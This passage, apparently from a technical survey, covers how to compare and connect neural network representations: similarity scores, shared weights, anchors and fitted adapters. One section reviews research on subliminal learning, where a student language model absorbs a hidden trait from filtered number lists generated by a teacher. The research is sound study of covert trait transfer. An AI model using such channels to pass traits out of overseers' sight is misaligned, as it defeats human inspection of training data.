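Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how similar each pair of inputs is in one model with how similar the same pair is in the other. Let X and Y be tables of the two models' vectors, with one row per input and each column shifted to average zero. The linear version is

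CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. For the compass models it is 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1.

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two sets of points remain after one is rotated or reflected to match the other as closely as possible. Both sets are usually centered and rescaled first. The distance is 0 for the compass models.

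Shared nearest neighbors is the simplest of the three. For every input, one finds the k closest other inputs in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. The score is the average overlap divided by k. With k = 2, the compass models score 100%.

| Measure | Differences it ignores | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | Rotation, reflection, offset, overall scale | Disagreement along weak directions |
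| Procrustes distance | The same, if one rescales first | The same, to a lesser degree |
| Shared nearest neighbors | All of these, and any distortion that keeps the same inputs closest | Actual distances, and relations between distant inputs |

All three scores are perfect for the compass models, yet B decodes none of A's messages correctly. The scores are designed to ignore the coordinates, which a decoder depends on. A high score therefore suggests that a simple adapter may exist, but it does not predict zero-shot decoding.

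A high CKA score can also hide a mismatch between two models' representations. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that CKA weights each shared direction by the square of its strength, while Procrustes distance uses the strength itself. With one shared direction of strength 10 and ten of strength 1, the strong direction supplies 91% of the CKA total (100 out of 110) and half of the Procrustes total (10 out of 20). If the message lies in the weak directions, CKA can stay high even when the message is lost.

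Finally, some of the score may be due to chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that CKA between unrelated vectors rises with the number of coordinates per input. For purely random vectors with d coordinates and n inputs, it is about d/(n + d), which is 0.8 for 4,096 coordinates and 1,024 inputs. Real representations are less spread out, so their chance level is lower, but not zero. The chance level for shared nearest neighbors, with k neighbors per input, is only k/(n − 1), about 1% for ten neighbors among 1,024 inputs. Gröger and colleagues recommend shuffling the inputs of one model many times, recomputing the score each time, and counting only what exceeds the shuffled scores.

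A low similarity score doesn't prove that two representations are incompatible. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* reports pairs of representations that look far apart when only rotations are allowed to align them, but nearly identical when the map between them can also stretch and skew.

### A hidden label and two kinds of student

Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025), in *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, report an experiment showing high similarity with weak agreement on one detail. They trained a small transformer, the teacher, on short artificial sentences with two labels. The public label recorded whether the first two words were the same. The private label was a pseudorandom yes-or-no value calculated from the words. They then trained student models to imitate only the teacher's public answers, and used a simple classifier to try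 to recover the private label from each student's vectors. Leakage is the classifier's accuracy minus 0.5, the accuracy expected from guessing.

| Student | Overall CKA with teacher | CKA along the private-label direction | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same start, same data | 0.979 | 0.630 | 0.236 |
| Same start, other data | 0.975 | 0.608 | 0.218 |
| Different seed, first run | 0.845 | 0.241 | 0.120 |
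| Different seed, second run | 0.922 | 0.207 | 0.133 |
| Different seed, other data | 0.974 | 0.248 | 0.200 |

Okatan and colleagues conclude that leakage depends on agreement along the direction that carries the hidden label, not on overall similarity. They summarize the result as leakage of about 0.24 for the same seed and 0.12 to 0.13 for different seeds, despite a CKA above 0.9, but one of the two different-seed students in that comparison had a CKA of only 0.845.

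The experiment supports the warning about CKA better than it supports the explanation. The paper uses "same seed" to mean a copy of the trained teacher, which contained the private label from the beginning. The copy's leakage is about the same as the teacher's, 0.219. The paper describes the leakage of the different-seed students as chance level, but leakage of 0.12 means 62% accuracy, and the error range excludes zero. Some of that leakage may not come from the teacher. The private label is a function of the words, so a classifier could beat guessing on any student that represents the words, even without transfer. The paper doesn't report results for a student trained without the teacher, which would have shown how much of the leakage arises this way.

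The last row is a problem for the explanation. That student agrees with the teacher along the private-label direction about as little as the other different-seed students do, yet it leaks far more. Coordinate freedom may be the reason. Okatan and colleagues found the direction in the teacher and used the same list of numbers as a direction in each student. In a student with its own coordinates, that direction has no particular meaning, so low agreement along it doesn't show that the private label is absent.

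### Whether models converge on one representation

If all capable models ended up with the same representation, they might easily read one another's vectors. Huh and colleagues' Platonic Representation Hypothesis, proposed in 2024, holds that models' representations converge as the models improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. Their evidence was that similarity scores between vision and language models rise with the models' ability.

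Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison on 204 pairs of vision and language models with 1,024 captioned images, and corrected for chance and for the search over layers. With these corrections, the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39. The correlation for shared nearest neighbors stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but not on the distances between them.

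*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the agreement between models extends beyond close neighbors. The paper compares each model's minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all inputs. More capable models shared more links. Agreement weakened when the shared links also had to match in length, and as this requirement became stricter, agreement increased less with capability.

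Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute parts of both results. They found that about 88% of the shared tree links just join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the tree adds little to the simpler measure. They also show that correcting for the search over layers can remove a trend. In one family of language models, the correction changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85, although the trend kept its direction at fixed layers. They therefore consider convergence in overall geometry an open question, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence.

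The answer would matter little for zero-shot decoding, because even two models that agreed on every distance could still differ by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, as the compass models do. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Maiorca (2026) starts from this combination of shared geometry and incompatible coordinates and presents fourteen methods for comparing or connecting models.

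The dispute matters when choosing an adapter. A rotation is enough if all distances agree, but if only the neighbors agree, the adapter may have to stretch or bend the space, and fitting it will take more examples. Comparisons of vision models with language models give little guidance on this for two models trained with the same recipe from different seeds, because those are much more closely related. Still, a shared recipe doesn't guarantee that distances agree. Shi and colleagues prove that even for a simple linear encoder and decoder, the training procedure determines whether distances agree from one run to the next.

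### From symptom to remedy

The checks in this table assume that both models decode their own vectors well.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An exact copy of the sender also fails | Wrong insertion layer, or a fault in the transfer | Insert the vector where it was taken from; repair the transfer |
| Decoding fails, but similarity is well above the score for shuffled inputs | Different coordinates | Fit an orthogonal map, or train the models with shared parts |
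| The receiver gives nearly the same output for every message | Different offset or scale | Subtract the sender's average, rescale, and add the receiver's average |
| A handful of coordinates make up most of the vector's length | Very large coordinates | Put all coordinates on a common scale before comparing or fitting, and restore the receiver's scale afterwards |
| Another pair of layers works better on new inputs | Layers at different stages of processing | Use that pair |
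| Decoding fails after the first word that the models split differently | Different tokenization | Match vectors by the characters they cover |
| A vector works only at its original place in the sequence | Different position signals | Remove the sender's position signal and apply the receiver's |
| A rotation leaves an error that more examples do not reduce, but a general linear map removes it | Stretched or skewed coordinates | Use the linear map |
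| A fresh decoder cannot find the information in the sender's vectors | The sender did not keep the information | Use another layer or retrain the sender; an adapter cannot help |

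## Compatibility through shared weights, starting points and reference points

Someone who controls how the models train, or the format of their messages, can prevent much of the mismatch instead of repairing it later with an adapter. Of the four main options, each requires the models to share less than the one before and gives a weaker guarantee.

| What the models share | What it costs | When it stops working |
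|---|---|---|
| All weights | No model can specialize, and every update has to reach all of them | When someone trains one copy further |
| A frozen part that reads or writes the messages | New models have to fit an old component, which can lower their accuracy | When the frozen part is a poor one, or does not include the interface |
| Starting weights | All models need the same architecture | When training conditions differ too much, which only a test can reveal |
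| Reference inputs (anchors) | Every model has to encode the anchors, and decoders have to learn new coordinates | When the models disagree about how inputs relate to the anchors |

Models with identical weights have compatible hidden representations because every copy computes the same function. The drawback is that teams have to coordinate changes. If one team fine-tunes its copy, the others must adopt the new weights or test whether their decoders still work.

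### A frozen part that every model trains against

A less restrictive option is to share only the decoder and keep its weights frozen, meaning unchanged, while each model trains its own encoder. An encoder can normally apply a coordinate change Q without raising its error because its decoder learns to undo Q. If the decoder D is frozen, the output stays correct only when

D(Q(E(x))) = D(E(x))

so the only changes left are those that D ignores. In the compass example, a model trained against A's decoder could not settle on B's layout, because A's decoder would read all four directions wrongly. Some freedom can remain. A linear decoder with m outputs ignores at least d − m directions of a vector with d numbers, so two encoders may still disagree along those directions.

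The frozen part has to include the interface. Marincat's relays shared a language model, but that model did not include the interface, so sharing it could not make their packets compatible.

### New models that can read old vectors

Search systems use frozen parts to keep a new model's vectors compatible with the ones already stored. An image search engine, for example, stores one vector for each picture and compares a query's vector with them. If a new model's vectors didn't match the stored ones, the engine's operators would have to process every picture again. Other software may also depend on the old vectors. *A Scalable and Efficient Signal Integration System for Job Matching* (2025) reports that retraining the models that use such vectors often stretches a migration to months or even quarters.

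Backward-compatible training produces a new model whose vectors can be compared directly with the old ones. The stored vectors can then be replaced gradually. *Learning Along the Arrow of Time* (2025) states the goal that searches should work at least about as well during the replacement as before. The opposite approach is to convert the old vectors to the new model's coordinates. *PoTAS* (2026) points out that this requires processing the whole collection before the new model can answer queries.

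Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, give the formal definition, which comes from Shen and colleagues (2020). For any two inputs i and j, with d as the distance between vectors:

d(newᵢ, oldⱼ) ≤ d(oldᵢ, oldⱼ) if i and j belong to the same class

d(newᵢ, oldⱼ) ≥ d(oldᵢ, oldⱼ) if they belong to different classes

The new model has to place a query at least as close to stored items of the same class as the old model did, and at least as far from items of other classes. Checking every pair is impractical for a large collection.

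Shen and colleagues' training method freezes the old model's last layer, a classifier that holds one reference direction for each class. The new encoder learns to produce vectors that the old classifier labels correctly. But according to *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025), models updated in this way frequently perform worse than models trained independently. The method also needs access to the old model, which the model's owner may not give.

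Developers can avoid that dependence by agreeing on a fixed classifier before anyone trains a model. A common choice is a regular simplex, in which the directions for all C classes are equally far apart and the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(C − 1). Three classes are 120° apart and four are about 109.5° apart, so adding a class later would move the existing directions. The developers therefore have to reserve places for future classes from the start.

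Ricci and colleagues do without the prior agreement and use the class scores as the representation. Two classifiers trained on the same labels both have a score for "cat" and a score for "dog", so the labels provide common coordinates. Their proof of compatibility requires more than 90° between classes, but with three classes, the ideal probability outputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are exactly 90° apart. Subtracting the center, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), gives (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, −1/3), which are 120° apart. The proof also assumes that each update makes the classes more compact. When an update adds classes, a fixed linear formula realigns the old ones.

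The vectors get longer as the number of classes grows, although storing only the largest scores saves most of the space. A more basic limitation is that class scores suit messages about known categories and offer no obvious way to transmit free text.

### When an old interface gets in the way

All of these methods assume the old interface is worth keeping. Marincat tested what happens when it isn't. The test used the relay whose cells could all read the whole problem and whose packets seldom worked elsewhere.

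The relay had to learn new operations described in new words, and each cell was now limited to its own part of the problem. Marincat trained three versions for 5,000 updates each. All three began with the same language model and the same trained additions inside it. They differed only in the interface (the parts that write packets, read packets and produce the final answer).

| Interface | Accuracy on three-step problems |
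|---|---|
| Inherited and frozen | 6.5% |
| Inherited and trainable | 16.9% |
| Started afresh | 85.7% |

Chance is 5.9%. The middle row is the most informative because training could change everything in this version that it could change in the fresh one. This version therefore had the capacity to learn the task, but training did not overcome its starting point in the time allowed. The result comes from one relay and one stream of training data, so it shows that an inherited interface can do serious harm, but not how often this happens.

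Marincat made the same comparison with two relays whose packets did work in other problems. Over four runs, final accuracy with an inherited interface ranged from 4.2 points lower to 2.5 points higher than with a fresh one. Inheritance did little harm but brought no large benefit, perhaps because an interface for only 17 values is easy to relearn. It is therefore worth checking that an interface's messages keep their meaning in a new context before freezing it.

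### Shared starting weights

Starting two models from the same weights fixes many of the arbitrary choices in advance, such as which coordinate begins with which role. Training then changes both models, but often not enough to undo this common layout. One way to test how far they have drifted is to blend their weights:

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂

If the error stays low for every α between 0 and 1, the two models lie in one connected low-loss region. Frankle and colleagues showed in 2019 that runs starting from the same weights can end up in such a region even if they see the data in a different order. For larger networks, the runs also had to share an early stretch of training. Copying a partly trained model is therefore safer than copying only its random initial weights.

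Two models in the same region are likely to use similar coordinates. Blending averages all their weights instead of swapping decoders, so it does not test decoding directly. In Marincat's audit, only one of the two pairs with a shared starting point was fully compatible.

Marincat's additional case study is a clearer warning. It compared a restricted relay with an unrestricted one. The two relays had identical starting weights and were trained on the same problems in the same order. They differed only in how much of the problem each cell could read and in the markers that identified each cell's own part in the unrestricted relay. Each score in the table is the share of 120 problems in which the final answer followed a packet carrying a different value.

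| Reader | Source of the packet | First handover | Second handover | Third handover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted twin | Itself | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Restricted twin | Unrestricted twin | 10.0% | 9.2% | 65.0% |
| Unrestricted twin | Itself | 6.7% | 18.3% | 42.5% |
| Unrestricted twin | Restricted twin | 5.0% | 5.8% | 27.5% |

At the first two handovers, neither twin could read the other's packets much better than chance. The unrestricted twin's failure is less informative because it read even its own packets poorly. The restricted twin may have failed because the unrestricted twin's packets used different coordinates, or because those packets made sense only together with the original problem.

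A shared starting point did not prevent the failure, because training conditions can affect both what a message contains and how the model writes it. Marincat examined this one pair after the main study, and the unrestricted twin was the only one of three unrestricted runs to learn the three-step task well.

### Subliminal learning

Evidence about shared starting points also comes from models that exchange ordinary text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from teacher output that has no apparent connection to the trait. They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named owls more often when asked for its favorite animal. The trait passed on mainly when the teacher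 and student came from the same base model.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a result that explains why a common start would help. Suppose both models begin with weights θ₀ and the teacher then changes by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of how strongly each output depends on each weight at θ₀. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by ηJᵀJΔ. The part of this change that points along Δ is proportional to

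ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

If the student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher on any input, even random noise, moves it toward the teacher's change or at worst perpendicular to it. This isn't guaranteed if they start from different weights, because the gap between their outputs then also reflects every other difference between the models.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, offer evidence that the link between owls and numbers is an accident of particular weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in a Gemma model and 1.3 times as strong in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened a link based on meaning. A student without the same accidental links would be unable to infer the animal from the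 numbers.

A shared base model does not always ensure transfer. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that favored cats and had the same base model. A student named cats 3% of the time when training could change all its weights, but 87% of the time when training was restricted to a very small set of added parameters. A failed transfer may therefore reflect the training settings.

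#### Which shared elements matter

In *Learning Through Noise*, Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) analyze the effect in a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. The network has two output layers, one for the ten digits and one whose outputs have no assigned meaning. The teacher learns digits through the first layer. During training, the student sees no digits and only learns to match the teacher's second-layer outputs on random noise. Brockers and colleagues then test the student on digits.

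A student with new random hidden layers still learned to recognize digits when it shared both output layers with the teacher, provided there were enough meaningless outputs. The effect persisted when the architecture changed. Randomizing the meaningless output layer greatly weakened the effect, and randomizing the digit layer reduced the student to chance. The two networks needed to share the pair of output layers, which fixed the coordinates for all the layers below, much as a frozen classifier does.

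Chauhan and Shah reach a similar conclusion in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, where they call the shared output layer a "common coordinate key". In their digit networks, freezing the student's output layer left the transfer intact, but freezing its input layer destroyed it because the student could no longer rearrange its hidden representations to match the teacher's.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, varied what real language models had in common. They had to retrain two models after discovering that some published models that supposedly had different starting weights actually had identical ones. For each combination, they counted the students that preferred the target animal more strongly than every control student. The last column gives the median gain in the animal's probability among only those students.

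| Models | What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Everything | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Pythia | Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia | Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Pythia | Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| OLMo | Everything | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo | Starting weights, but not training text | 37% | 2.1 points |
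| OLMo | Training text, but not starting weights | 48% | 3.4 points |
| OLMo | Neither | 37% | 2.5 points |

Every row is clearly above chance, so none of these elements is strictly necessary. Using the same model works best by far. A shared starting point helped noticeably in Pythia, but in OLMo it gave no advantage over sharing neither. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to need long training that made the students worse at ordinary language.

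#### Exceptions across model families

Training on number lists can pass a preference from one model family to another, but weakly. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

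Stronger exceptions may depend on information that any model can use. When Tang and colleagues let students learn from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But those probabilities include the ones for animal names, and in a related test with a smaller Pythia model as teacher and a larger one as student, leaving out the animal names removed almost all the transfer.

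Draganov and colleagues reported that a liking for Catholicism can also spread between model families through prose answers that never mention it. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of these answers. With a stricter filter, student models named Catholicism about half as often. In these cases, the models may share a reference point through ordinary vocabulary rather than through their weights.

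Models from the same family are partly compatible. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) compared two variants of OLMo-3, one tuned to follow instructions and one to reason at length. A direction that represents a trait in one variant helped predict the number lists that the other variant produced under that trait's influence, though it predicted the first variant's own lists better. Directions from one family did not help predict lists from a different family.

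### Agreed reference points

The last option requires no shared weights. Each model describes a vector by its similarity to the vectors of a set of reference inputs, called anchors. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication*. It has five steps.

1. Everyone agrees on a list of anchors in a fixed order.
2. Each model encodes the anchors and stores the resulting vectors.
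3. The sender encodes its message and calculates the cosine similarity between this vector and each of its anchor vectors.
4. It sends the list of similarities, called the relative representation.
5. The receiver reads the list with a decoder trained on relative representations.

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, computed as

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. Rotating or reflecting a whole space leaves these angles unchanged, and so does multiplying every vector by the same positive number.

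For the compass models, north and east can serve as anchors. All the models' vectors have length 1, so the similarity is the product u · v.

| | West | North (anchor) | East (anchor) | West relative to the anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) |
| Model B | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, −1) | (0, −1) |

The two models have different vectors for west, but its relative representation is (0, −1) in both. North alone would not be enough as an anchor to distinguish east from west, because both have a similarity of 0 to it. A relative representation has one number per anchor, so models whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions can use the same format.

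Moschella and colleagues tested the method on image autoencoders trained with different seeds and on text classifiers built on four pretrained encoders. They trained separate decoders for ordinary and relative representations, then swapped the decoders without further training.

| Task and measure | Ordinary, own decoder | Ordinary, swapped | Relative, own decoder | Relative, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
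| Image reconstruction, error (lower is better) | 1.6 | 100.6 | 2.8 | 8.2 |
| Type of question, F1 score (higher is better) | 91.7 | 21.5 | 88.1 | 75.9 |
| Star rating of a review, F1 score (higher is better) | 55.4 | 19.0 | 48.9 | 33.2 |

Relative representations made most of the swaps useful but far from perfect, and they slightly reduced accuracy even without a swap. The anchors did not have to be identical inputs. With translated reviews as anchors, a classifier trained on an English encoder's output scored 82.8 on a simpler positive-or-negative task when given a Spanish encoder's output, compared with 43.7 for ordinary vectors.

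The original method can fail badly with language models. *Improving Relative Representations with Learned Anchors and Whitened Inner Products* (Svendsen, Jakobsen and colleagues, 2026) used relative representations to match sentences between four small language models, including GPT-2 and TinyLlama. With randomly chosen anchors and cosine similarity, the closest match was the right sentence less than 2% of the time in 11 of the 12 directions between models.

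One reason is that cosine similarity depends on where the vectors are centered. With the offset of 5 from the earlier compass example, model A's west would become (4, 0) and its east (6, 0), and the cosine between these opposites would be 1. Besides having such offsets, language models' vectors are often stretched much further along some directions than others. Svendsen and colleagues therefore replace the cosine with

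s(x, a) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ)

where μ is the model's average vector and Σ describes how its vectors spread in each direction. In its exact form, this similarity is unaffected by any shift, rotation or linear stretch. They also replace single anchors with learned weighted averages of many inputs, using the same weights in every model. Together, the two changes raised correct matches to between 82% and 96%. The sentences all came from templates, however, and finding a sentence among known candidates is easier than decoding it.

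Other extensions reduce the need for anchors or broaden their use. Maiorca's thesis includes one method that estimates more anchor pairs from a few known ones, and another that combines several similarity measures to avoid guessing which one fits. *ReLATE* (2026) learns anchors that connect image and text models, and lists earlier uses such as combining the predictions of different language models and reusing parts of trained agents.

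This approach still needs anchors with matching meanings in both models, and the better versions need many of them. In an image test, Svendsen and colleagues' method reached its full accuracy only with 5,000 to 10,000 shared examples. No choice of anchors is certain to work if the models differ in which inputs they represent as similar, or if one space is a strongly bent version of the other.

The decoder also has to learn the new coordinates. Model B's original decoder would read the relative vector (0, −1) as east, because (0, −1) is B's own vector for east. Anyone who cannot retrain the decoder has to convert the message back into B's coordinates by finding the vector whose similarities to B's north and east are 0 and −1. This is (0, 1), B's own vector for west.

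## Fitting an adapter between two trained models

An adapter leaves both trained models unchanged, and the receiver keeps its original decoder. Most adapters are a single matrix, and fitting one takes a small fraction of the compute needed to train a model. Each adapter works in one direction between two particular models, so connecting ten models to one another would take 90 adapters. This is one reason to connect many models through a common space instead.

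### The procedure

1. Choose the layer that supplies the sender's vectors and the layer where they enter the receiver.
2. Run the same inputs through both models and save the vectors as paired examples. Set whole documents aside for testing, because tokens from the same text resemble each other.
3. If the models split text differently, match their token positions.
4. Subtract each model's average vector and divide by its typical spread, using only the fitting examples to calculate both. After conversion, undo this step with the receiver's values.
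5. Fit the simplest map first, and move to a more flexible one only if it does better on the held-out examples.
6. Test the map on held-out inputs, including kinds of input that the fitting examples did not contain.
7. Insert the converted vectors into the receiver and compare its output with what it produces from its own vectors.

For the first step, *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025) fixes a layer in the smaller model and searches the larger one for the layer whose vectors correlate best with that layer's on a small sample. Comparing similarity scores for matching and mismatched inputs can also show in advance whether an adapter is worth fitting. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) compared five language models of about a billion weights, built by different groups for five different languages. Their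 last-layer similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), was 0.61 to 0.84 for matching sentences and about 0.18 for mismatched ones.

*Ventriloquist LLMs* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) uses character positions for the third step. It pairs each receiver token with the sender token that ends at the same character, or with the next one to end if there is no exact match. Suppose the receiver splits "unreadable" into "un", "read" and "able", and the sender splits it into "un" and "readable". The receiver's "read" ends at the sixth character, so it is paired with the sender's "readable", which ends at the tenth. The sender's vector then reflects letters the receiver has not reached yet. Dropping such pairs avoids this problem if enough others remain.

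New kinds of input matter because two models' representations can be more similar for some inputs than for others. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports the highest similarity for natural sentences and lower similarity for lists of real words (0.38), sentences with made-up words (0.34) and lists of made-up words (0.31). An adapter that works on ordinary prose may therefore do worse on product codes or passwords.

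The last step is necessary because a small average error in the vectors doesn't guarantee good output. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) fitted maps that compensate for flipping an image upside down. From the third layer of their network onward, the maps with the smaller vector error led to more classification errors. The remaining error affects the output only if it lies in directions that the receiver uses.

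### Deriving Procrustes alignment

Let A be a table of the sender's vectors and B a table of the receiver's, with one row per input in the same order. Procrustes alignment finds the orthogonal matrix Q that minimizes

‖AQ − B‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2 tr(QᵀAᵀB)

where tr is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The first term is ‖A‖² and not ‖AQ‖² because an orthogonal map changes no lengths. Only the last term depends on Q, so the best Q makes tr(QᵀM) as large as possible, where M = AᵀB is the cross-product matrix. Each entry of M multiplies one of the sender's coordinates by one of the receiver's and adds up the results over all examples.

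The singular value decomposition writes any matrix as M = USVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and S has non-negative numbers s₁, s₂, … on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Moving the last factor of a product to the front does not change the trace, so

tr(QᵀUSVᵀ) = tr(VᵀQᵀUS) = s₁z₁₁ + s₂z₂₂ + …, with Z = VᵀQᵀU

Z is a product of orthogonal matrices and therefore orthogonal itself, which means that none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every diagonal entry equals 1. Z is then the identity matrix, and solving for Q gives

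Q = UVᵀ

In the compass example, the paired examples are north and east. A has the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and B has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1). The cross-product matrix M = AᵀB has the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). M is already a rotation, so U can be M while S and V are identity matrices, which makes Q equal to M.

To convert a vector, multiply its first number by Q's first row and its second number by Q's second row, then add the results. South is (0, −1) in model A:

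0 × (0, −1) + (−1) × (1, 0) = (−1, 0)

West is (−1, 0):

(−1) × (0, −1) + 0 × (1, 0) = (0, 1)

Both are model B's own vectors for these directions, although the fit used neither.

The example needs no centering because the four directions average to zero in each model. If the computer had to estimate the average from north and east alone, the two centered points would lie on one line. A quarter turn and a reflection would then fit equally well, so choosing between them would require a third pair.

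### Maps that stretch and bend

Ordinary least squares drops the requirement that the map be orthogonal and looks for any matrix W that minimizes ‖AW − B‖². An affine map also adds a constant vector. Ridge regression adds a penalty on large entries in W and has the solution

W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀB

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the sender's vectors have a total squared length of s along one of their principal directions, summed over all fitting examples. Ridge regression keeps a share s/(s + λ) of what ordinary least squares would assign to that direction. With λ = 1, it keeps 99% if s is 100 and only 1% if s is 0.01. The map thus relies mainly on directions that the examples cover well.

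| Map | For it | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal (Procrustes) | Keeps all distances; needs the fewest examples; its transpose converts in the other direction | Cannot undo stretching or skewing; vectors of different lengths need padding |
| Linear or affine, by least squares | Can stretch and skew; accepts vectors of different lengths | Unreliable when pairs are few compared with dimensions |
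| Linear or affine, by ridge regression | More stable with noisy or overlapping examples | Weakens rare directions, which may carry the message; λ needs tuning on held-out data |
| Small neural network | Can bend the space | Needs the most varied examples; can memorize them or learn the task itself |

### How many pairs it takes

A linear map between two spaces of d dimensions has d² entries. Each pair of sender and receiver vectors supplies d equations, so d pairs determine the map if the sender's vectors are independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). An affine map has d more entries and requires d + 1 pairs. For vectors of 4,096 numbers, 4,097 pairs would therefore determine about 16.8 million entries. Language models yield one pair for each matched token, so a few long articles would supply enough.

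These counts assume an exact linear relation. In practice, part of the receiver's vector is unpredictable from the sender's. Let σ² be the variance of this unpredictable part, which acts as noise in the fit. If the vectors are normally distributed, a least-squares map fitted on n pairs has these average squared errors:

on the fitting pairs: σ²(1 − d/n)

on new inputs: σ²(1 + d/(n − d − 1))

| Pairs, for d = 1,000 | Error on the fitting pairs | Error on new inputs |
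|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 0.09 σ² | 11.1 σ² |
| 2,000 | 0.50 σ² | 2.0 σ² |
| 10,000 | 0.90 σ² | 1.1 σ² |

With exactly 1,000 pairs, the map fits every pair exactly, including the noise, and its error on new inputs is very large. A neural network with enough hidden units can memorize far more pairs than it has input dimensions, so a low error on the fitting pairs is no evidence that a flexible map works. When Lenc and Vedaldi fitted maps with about a million entries on 1,000 images, ordinary least squares overfitted badly. Ridge regression did much better, and maps with only five nonzero entries per output did best.

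Correlated examples raise the number needed further, because a thousand tokens from one article add less information than a thousand from different articles. Narrow data have a similar effect. If all the fitting texts are film reviews, the representations hardly vary along the directions that distinguish chemical terms, so the examples contain almost no information about how to convert those directions.

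Gorbett and Jana measured this effect with text embeddings, which are single vectors for whole texts. They converted OpenAI's embeddings into the coordinates of Google's Gemini embeddings and applied a classifier trained on Gemini's vectors. On one dataset with 14 topics, a map fitted on texts from the same dataset reached 98.6% accuracy. A map fitted on unrelated text reached 53.5%, and adding 128 examples from the dataset raised this to 94.1%. On a news dataset, the map fitted on unrelated text reached 85.9%, compared with 92.1% for Gemini's own vectors. The first dataset shows that the choice of fitting text can make a large difference, although Gorbett and Jana describe the relation between two models as largely independent of the task.

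An orthogonal map can be useful even when it is fitted on fewer pairs than the vectors have dimensions. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) fitted one between the word vectors of a small French model and those of GPT-2, using 194 word pairs. For 48 held-out pairs, the closest match was the correct translation 69% of the time, about ten times the chance level. GPT-2's vectors have at least 768 dimensions, so 194 pairs leave much of the map undetermined. This matters less for picking a word from a list than for decoding.

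### From stitched image networks to latent space translation

Researchers first used such adapters to study image classifiers. Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a trained linear map, a method now known as model stitching. The later layers came from AlexNet, which by itself misclassified 43% of test images. Without a map, the combined network misclassified over 99%. With a map after the first layer, its error matched AlexNet's 43%. With a map after the fifth layer, the error was 50% when the early layers came from a network trained on the same images as AlexNet, and 65% when they came from one trained to recognize places.

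*Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak, 2021) applied the method to networks trained from different random seeds. The paper defines the stitching penalty as the error of the combined network minus the receiver's own error. For several architectures trained to sort small pictures into ten classes, the penalty was at most about 3 percentage points at every layer. This also held for networks trained on separate sets of pictures. A sender trained on 25,000 pictures improved a receiver trained on 10,000. CKA sometimes gave very low similarity scores to representations that stitched together well, perhaps because it also counts differences that don't affect the receiver's output.

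These studies trained the map on the classification task. In *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023), Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues instead fitted the map only on paired vectors. They took encoders with different architectures, trained a linear classifier on each one's vectors, and gave each classifier the converted vectors of the other encoders. The table shows average accuracy over all combinations. It also includes relative representations, the anchor method described earlier, for comparison.

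| Task | Own encoder | No map | Relative | Orthogonal | Linear | Affine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
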